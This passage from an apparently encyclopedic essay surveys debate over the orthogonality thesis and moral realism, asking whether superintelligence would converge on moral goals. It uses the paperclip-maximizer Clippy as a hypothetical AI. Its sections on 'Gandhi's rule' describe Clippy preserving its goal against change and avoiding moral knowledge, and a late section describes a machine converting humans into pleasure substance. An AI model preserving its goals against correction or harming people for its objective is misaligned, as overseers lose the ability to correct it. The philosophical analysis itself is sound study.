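2. A sufficiently intelligent agent would find out which are which.
3. An agent that found out would pursue the worthwhile ends and drop the rest.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, calls the combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. He is skeptical of it but doesn't rule it out. He remarks on how benign the universe would be if it were true, since the laws of nature would guarantee that any matter that became intelligent enough would start working against what is objectively bad.

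The forum post *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false* defends a version of the argument based on tendencies. Intelligent agents tend to have true beliefs, including true moral beliefs, and moral beliefs constrain final goals, so superintelligent agents are likely to be moral. One reader objected that combining several tendencies doesn't make the conclusion likely. Even if realism were certain, two further steps with a 70 percent chance each would both hold only about half the time.

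### Are there such truths?

Dung cites a 2020 survey of philosophers in which 65 percent of specialists in metaethics, the study of the nature of morality, accepted or leaned toward moral realism, and about 26 percent accepted or leaned toward anti-realism.

The arguments for moral realism remain in dispute. Bentham's Bulldog has defended it partly on the grounds that English speakers treat moral claims as statements that can be true or false. *Contra Bentham's Bulldog on Moral Realism* replies that many languages give nouns genders, and this doesn't show that a table is objectively feminine. Its author is agnostic about realism and finds it plausible only if God exists.

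Bentham's Bulldog also offers a wager, arguing that if realism is false, nothing matters, so it wouldn't be bad if everyone died. He gives this reasoning even odds of being right, which leaves a 7.5 percent chance that realism is false and the wager fails. He then writes as though realism had a 92.5 percent chance of being true, but a wager can't make a theory more likely. At most, it can help us decide which possibilities to worry about. If nothing has objective worth, Clippy can't discover that something does, and the wager gives it no reason to stop. Many people who reject realism would also deny that nothing matters. Häggström mentions the philosopher Simon Blackburn, who isn't a realist in this sense but says he is just as certain as the realists that stomping on babies is wrong.

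Realism also leaves open which ends are worthwhile. A reader of *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false* pointed out that if our moral beliefs are badly wrong, the correct ones could look nearly arbitrary to us. Realism alone doesn't rule out that the Pebblesorters were right. Most realists would find this absurd because of what they already believe about value, but a machine that started with other beliefs might not.

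### Would intelligence find them?

Chappell is a realist who thinks that intelligence alone wouldn't find the moral truth. In a comment on Bentham's Bulldog's post, he uses Parfit's distinction between procedural rationality, which is deliberating well, and substantive rationality, which also requires wanting what one has reason to want. Chappell says that procedural rationality roughly corresponds to intelligence and substantive rationality to wisdom, so an agent could be perfectly intelligent and still want something crazy.

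He pictures all possible sets of beliefs as a spider web with no single center but many clusters, each a coherent and defensible view of the world. A thinker starts somewhere on the web, and good reasoning leads along a strand toward greater coherence, which usually means toward a cluster. The true view is also coherent, but a neutral observer could not tell it apart from the coherent false ones.

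Suppose the web had a thousand clusters, each drawing in an equal share of starting points. A perfect reasoner that started at random would have a one in a thousand chance of reaching the truth. More intelligence might get it to its cluster sooner, but wouldn't change which cluster it reached. Chappell thinks people can reasonably believe they are on the right track in ethics, but only because they started with roughly the right values.

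Bentham's Bulldog asked whether an arbitrarily clever agent could also fail to learn what is possible. Chappell answered that this depends on whether false views about possibility are incoherent. If they are, an agent that keeps removing contradictions will eventually drop them. False moral views don't seem incoherent, so the same method would not remove them.

Bentham's Bulldog and Chappell disagree about what reasoning is. Bentham's Bulldog thinks it lets us grasp deep new truths as well as make our existing beliefs fit together. For example, someone who saw nothing wrong with the Tuesday man's indifference might come to see the fault by thinking about it. People do report such insights, but as Chappell says, plenty of smart philosophers hold misguided views, and they have presumably had insights of their own. Bentham's Bulldog replies that smart people also disagree about consciousness,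 and that a superintelligence would presumably settle that question. The comparison helps him only if any good reasoner would recognize the right answer in ethics, which Chappell denies.

Ethics also differs from mathematics in how mistakes affect Clippy's goal. If Clippy gets its arithmetic wrong, its factories may fall down, so it has a motive to find the error. If it is wrong about what has objective worth, it still makes just as many paperclips. It needs to know what people believe about right and wrong to predict what they will do, but not whether those beliefs are correct.

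A few philosophers think that consistency alone would be enough. Alan Gewirth argued in 1978 that every agent must accept his Principle of Generic Consistency, and so must respect all other agents' rights to freedom and well-being. *General purpose intelligence* mentions this as one source of the surprisingly common idea that any intelligent being would behave morally. If Gewirth was right, Clippy would contradict itself whenever it turned someone into paperclips, and could discover this by procedural reasoning. But it is hard to see how Clippy would contradict itself by saying that it needs freedom to make paperclips and that other people's freedom gets in the way. Smith's argument from coherence has much the same gap.

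Evidence from clever humans doesn't settle the matter either. *General purpose intelligence* lists famous scientists and mathematicians whose ethics were "all over the map", from the humanitarian Darwin to the vindictive Newton and the bomber Ted Kaczynski. Dung discusses an opposing argument from the philosopher Peter Railton, who points to cognitive deficits in psychopaths and suggests that learning to notice what matters ethically and learning to notice what matters in other problems depend on each other. If so, developers couldn't easily remove one ability without damaging the other, and superintelligent machines would tend to be good at ethics by default. Humans are a narrow sample, though, because they all have much the same brain and nearly all start with some concern for themselves and a few other people.

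### Would finding them change what the agent wants?

Hume thought that beliefs alone can't motivate anyone to act. If he was right, Clippy could be certain that paperclips are worthless and still have no motivation to stop pursuing them. Bostrom notes that Hume's view would support the orthogonality thesis, but he doesn't want to rely on it. He gives three ways in which the thesis could be true even if some beliefs about value do motivate action.

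- The agent might have other desires that are strong enough to override the belief.
- An agent might become arbitrarily intelligent without acquiring the beliefs that motivate.
- Someone might build an intelligent system so alien that nothing in it corresponds to human beliefs and desires.

A small extension of the formula for expected utility shows how overriding desires would work. Let *v*(*o*) be the objective worth of an outcome, and let *k* be how strongly the agent's knowledge of that worth moves it. The agent then scores outcomes by

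*u*(*o*) + *k* · *v*(*o*).

For Clippy as usually described, *k* is zero. Suppose instead that knowing the moral truth influences it, with *k* = 1,000. Keeping its goal would give it 1,000,000 paperclips and an outcome with an objective worth of −100, and switching to human welfare would give it 1,000 paperclips and an outcome worth +100. The scores are 900,000 for keeping the goal and 101,000 for switching, so Clippy keeps making paperclips. It would switch only if *k* were above 4,995.

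*If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false* acknowledges that even a perfectly rational and intelligent agent might fail to be moral on the more cautious of the two views it considers. On that view, believing that something is wrong gives a sufficiently rational agent some motivation not to do it, but other motivations could outweigh this one.

Bentham's Bulldog has two answers to the point about overriding desires. The first is that developers train AI systems and don't write values into them directly. But a trained desire could be just as strong as a programmed one. His second answer is that even an agent with a powerful drive to make paperclips would see, once it had experienced pleasure, that pleasure was more worth bringing about. He points out that people have overcome evolved instincts such as disgust by reflecting on them. But those people usually cared about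 something else that the instinct got in the way of, such as treating others fairly.

The appeal to experience also assumes that the machine can feel pleasure. Bentham's Bulldog thinks that a machine clever enough to destroy the world would plausibly be conscious. If it wasn't, he thinks it might try to become conscious, much as people might want to try an unfamiliar experience if many aliens told them it was the one good thing in the universe. But people might try it because they want good experiences, while Clippy would try to become conscious only if it expected to get more paperclips that way.

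The other two possibilities on Bostrom's list don't depend on the strength of any desire. First, an agent could be perfectly intelligent, in his sense of the word, and still lack some other faculty needed to understand moral facts fully. The facts might move everyone who fully understood them, but this agent never would understand them fully. Second, a system might have nothing like beliefs or desires and still steer the world very effectively toward paperclips. An argument about which beliefs produce which desires wouldn't apply to it.

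If moral knowledge could change Clippy's goal, Clippy would have a reason to avoid acquiring it. Suppose it foresees that fully grasping the moral truth would raise its *k* from zero to 10,000. It would then give up paperclips, a loss of 999,000 by its present standard. By Gandhi's rule, it should avoid the subject, just as Gandhi refuses the pill. To do so, Clippy would have to foresee the change before grasping the truth, and a very fast learner might grasp it by accident first. But anyone who relies on moral knowledge to change Clippy's goal can't assume that Clippy would seek that knowledge.

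### The professor who doesn't care

Strong moral internalism holds that anyone who sincerely judges that they morally ought to do something is necessarily motivated to do it. Externalists deny this. In the survey Dung cites, 41 percent of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned toward internalism and 45 percent toward externalism. If views on realism and internalism were unrelated, about 27 percent would favor both (0.65 × 0.41). Dung thinks realists are clearly more likely than others to be externalists, so the true share is probably lower.

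Many internalists also hold only the weaker view that moral judgments motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational. Clippy is not psychologically normal and may not be practically rational in the required sense.

To give the realist the best chance, Dung assumes the strong form of internalism and argues that it still doesn't help. He considers amoralists, people who understand moral theory very well but don't care about morality. An amoralist could be a professor of ethics who writes excellent papers and gives sound advice, but feels no motivation to follow it. Strong internalists don't deny that such a professor could exist, but they say the professor isn't making genuine moral judgments, perhaps because the professor uses "ought" to mean only what other people call obligatory.

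So internalism is a view about what counts as a moral judgment, and we can't use it to predict what a machine will be motivated to do after reading a lot of ethics. Similarly, deciding to call people chefs only if they enjoy cooking wouldn't make anyone in a restaurant kitchen enjoy it. If a superintelligence says that killing is wrong but keeps turning people into paperclips, the strong internalist will reach the conclusion, which Dung calls "not comforting," that it didn't sincerely judge killing to be wrong.

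A realist might answer that the machine has then failed to learn something, so it is less intelligent than we supposed. But Dung disqualifies the machine's judgments because they don't motivate it, and he thinks this has nothing to do with how intelligent it is. A second machine could make all the same predictions and plans, and differ only in caring about the answer.

Humans seem to change their final goals after moral reflection, so Dung needs to explain why a machine wouldn't. He suggests that our real final goals may be basic biological drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which people don't reason themselves out of. This seems doubtful, since people go on hunger strikes and some give their lives for strangers. He also suggests that human goals may depend on human reasoning in a way that the goals of AI systems don't. This is easier to defend because it concerns how developers make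 the machines.

Many AI systems learn by reinforcement learning, in which developers specify a reward and the system gets better at obtaining it. Dung points out that developers can train a system to excel at earning more or less any reward, such as the score in a video game. Some of these systems have learned to collect points indefinitely by moving in circles, and their skill at this hasn't made them stop. He concludes that refuting the orthogonality thesis requires showing that an agent can't learn certain abilities unless it has certain goals. Nobody knows whether developers could use more or less any reward to train a system to handle the full range of difficult real-world tasks. If they couldn't, superintelligence would put some limits on goals, though these might have little to do with ethics.

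### Müller and Cannon's dilemma

Much of this depends on treating intelligence as skill at reaching goals, which Müller and Cannon call instrumental intelligence. They object that the case for AI risk switches between this meaning and a general intelligence like ours. They try to repair the argument by using one meaning throughout, but don't think it works with either.

Müller and Cannon doubt that a machine with only instrumental intelligence would be dangerous. A superhuman chess program has no information about the world beyond the board. To threaten anyone, it would have to consider things outside the game, such as the fact that it can't win if someone switches it off. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who keeps reconsidering what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. A dangerous machine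 has to think like the general. They ask why a machine that can reconsider its problem this broadly wouldn't also ask whether winning is worth it.

Müller and Cannon illustrate this with a vastly improved Go program. In the usual stories, it can think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, or of killing all humans to improve its chances. Yet it never seems to think that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, or that some things matter more than winning at Go. They say the line between these thoughts "seems to be arbitrary".

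Häggström replies that a superintelligence can consider the thought that killing everyone is bad without accepting it, just as it can consider the thought that the moon is made of green cheese. Whether it should agree depends on what "bad" means. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", then killing everyone isn't bad in itself, and a clever machine won't think it is. If "bad" means "breaks the Ten Commandments" or "reduces the world's pleasure minus its suffering", the machine can agree that killing everyone is bad and do it anyway, since its goal has nothing to do with either. The thought would stop the machine only if "bad" had an objective meaning that motivates anyone who understands it.

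Häggström also replies to Müller and Cannon's list of four things that might keep a generally intelligent machine from changing its goal. They found all four implausible, while he rejects two and defends versions of the other two.

| What might keep the goal in place | Häggström's reply |
|---|---|
| The machine can't reflect on its goals. | It can, because a superintelligence can do any thinking that humans can. |
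| It can reflect on its goals but doesn't. | It will often reflect on its instrumental goals and sometimes on its final goal. How often may depend on its design. |
| It reflects on its final goal but never revises it. | This is nearly right. It judges any new goal by its present one, so it will rarely switch except in response to threats or bargains. |
| It revises its goal but doesn't act on the new one. | This makes no sense, because an AI's goal is whatever it acts to achieve. |

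His case therefore rests mostly on Gandhi's rule, and he admits a weakness in it. The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors once asked him why Clippy couldn't recognize by some more fundamental measure that preserving ecosystems was a better goal, and switch to it. Häggström answered that a machine that did this had never really had the goal of maximizing paperclips, only of making them until something worthier turned up. He now calls this answer a bit circular, because it assumes that an intelligent agent can have a stable final goal like Clippy's, which is impossible if the Tall Order is true.

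Müller and Cannon's best evidence is that humans revise their goals. Häggström suggests that people may do this because they are confused about what their final goals are and try out several until one suits them. He may be right, but the same evidence fits the view that people sometimes discover better goals, and we can't tell which explanation is correct by watching people.

Müller and Cannon also consider whether a machine could have moral insight without moral motivation. They think this possibility would need a good deal of defense, and they ask whether a superintelligence without motivation would threaten anyone. But Clippy lacks only moral motivation and has a great deal of non-moral motivation.

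### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Language models have made it much harder to believe that a clever machine would misunderstand ethics. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) draws on 13,058 decisions made by AIs or robots in 783 works of science fiction. A language model classified the reasons for the problematic decisions, most often as misinterpreted directives (14.8 percent) or utilitarian calculation (14.6 percent). Real models do better than these fictional machines. The paper finds that the model it tested understands ethical nuances and human intentions in the paperclip scenario, and suggests that this challenges the orthogonality thesis.

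Dung's distinction applies here. A model that explains why nobody should turn people into paperclips has shown that it knows what people think about this, and perhaps that it reasons well about ethics. The thesis allows for both. To challenge the thesis, researchers would need evidence that a model can't become this good at reasoning about ethics without also caring about it.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) uses the same sort of evidence for a more modest point. It argues that we can't simply assume a superintelligence would understand morality or human instructions so poorly that it would take a badly worded goal literally. This argument counts against stories in which Clippy's makers ask for paperclips and the machine misunderstands them, but it doesn't rule out a machine that understands what they meant and pursues something else. The paper also accepts that goals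 may generalize wrongly to some degree in new environments.

Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, is one of the more hopeful recent writers on what she calls natural alignment. If moral truths are real in the way mathematical truths are, she thinks there is "a decent chance" that humans and AI will come to agree about them. She isn't certain, because nobody knows what these truths are or how to discover them. She also says that recognizing an obligation doesn't force anyone to fulfill it, since a free agent must be able to do the wrong thing. So even on her view, a machine could keep its goal while knowing that it ought to drop it.

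Sekatskaya describes a second route to shared moral rules, one that doesn't need realism. Sharks and dolphins evolved similar bodies separately because both had to move through water, and the need to cooperate might likewise lead agents to similar rules. Hardly any social species could survive without a rule against killing members of one's own group. But a machine able to rewrite itself could delete its moral sense once it no longer needed to cooperate. Sekatskaya thinks that a machine with real moral values could refuse to do this, just as people who care about babies would refuse a "Psychopathy Pill", though she doubts that it would keep values that people were using to control it. Her reasoning is Gandhi's rule again, and it applies equally to Clippy's love of paperclips.

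Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn governments against relying on a superintelligence to recognize moral insights and act on them. They write that philosophers dispute whether sufficiently intelligent creatures would converge on certain moral insights, and that a superintelligence might recognize those insights without acting on them. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* likewise lists the objective moral good among the final goals that great intelligence doesn't guarantee.

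Heylighen rejects the thesis for language models without appealing to moral truth. He argues that intelligence can't work without values because of the frame problem, the difficulty of knowing what is relevant. The possible consequences of an action multiply so fast that no physical computer could examine them all. Someone choosing what to buy could consider price, safety, beauty and many other things, and might have no exact way to weigh them. People manage because their values direct their attention, and Heylighen thinks language models manage because they have absorbed those values from human writing.

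This is a good reason to expect an intelligent machine to have values of some kind, but a weaker reason to expect moral ones. Caring about paperclips would also narrow a machine's search, since it would attend to steel prices and ignore sunsets. Heylighen would reply that nobody could compute how every action would affect paperclips either. But a machine could get by with rough estimates, as people do when they pursue their own goals.

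In *Meta-ethics and AI*, Lu (2026) proposes that an AI would have an ethics of its own only if it could derive moral principles for itself, intend to act on them, and revise them when it found inconsistencies. Lu doesn't think current language models meet even the first requirement. Dung's amoral professor, who can derive and revise principles without ever intending to act on them, would fail only the second.

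### A standard outside the agent

If realism is true, Clippy's goal may be arbitrary by an objective standard as well as by human ones, whether or not Clippy ever finds out. But Clippy would have a motive to change only if it was built to respond to that standard. A machine that made paperclips only to promote whatever has objective worth would stop if it learned that paperclips have none, because its makers gave it a reason to care. Clippy, whose *k* is zero, could learn the same thing and carry on, and extra intelligence would not give it that reason.

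The truth may lie somewhere between intelligent agents being able to have any goal and all of them converging on one. Häggström credits Armstrong with suggesting that we think of an agent's changing goal as a path through the space of possible goals, and ask where such paths could end. The orthogonality thesis implies that they could end almost anywhere, and the Tall Order implies that they all end in the same place. There might also be a moderate number of end points, like the clusters on Chappell's web, and developers would then have to start a machine close enough to a good end point. Training on human writing may help, though how much is uncertain.

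Developers who wanted to be safe might build a machine that pursues only what is objectively worthwhile, but they couldn't be sure of liking what it discovered. Häggström recalls Bostrom's 2014 discussion of a case in which the objectively correct morality is to maximize pleasure. The machine would then have strong moral reasons to turn all the matter it could reach, including us, into whatever substance feels the most pleasure per kilogram. Bostrom suggested a compromise that would leave the Milky Way for humans and devote the rest of the accessible universe to pleasure. Bentham's Bulldog accepts the harder conclusion that the machine should kill us if doing so would be objectively good.

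The machine might instead discover that nothing has objective worth. It would then need a fallback goal, which its makers would have had to choose themselves.
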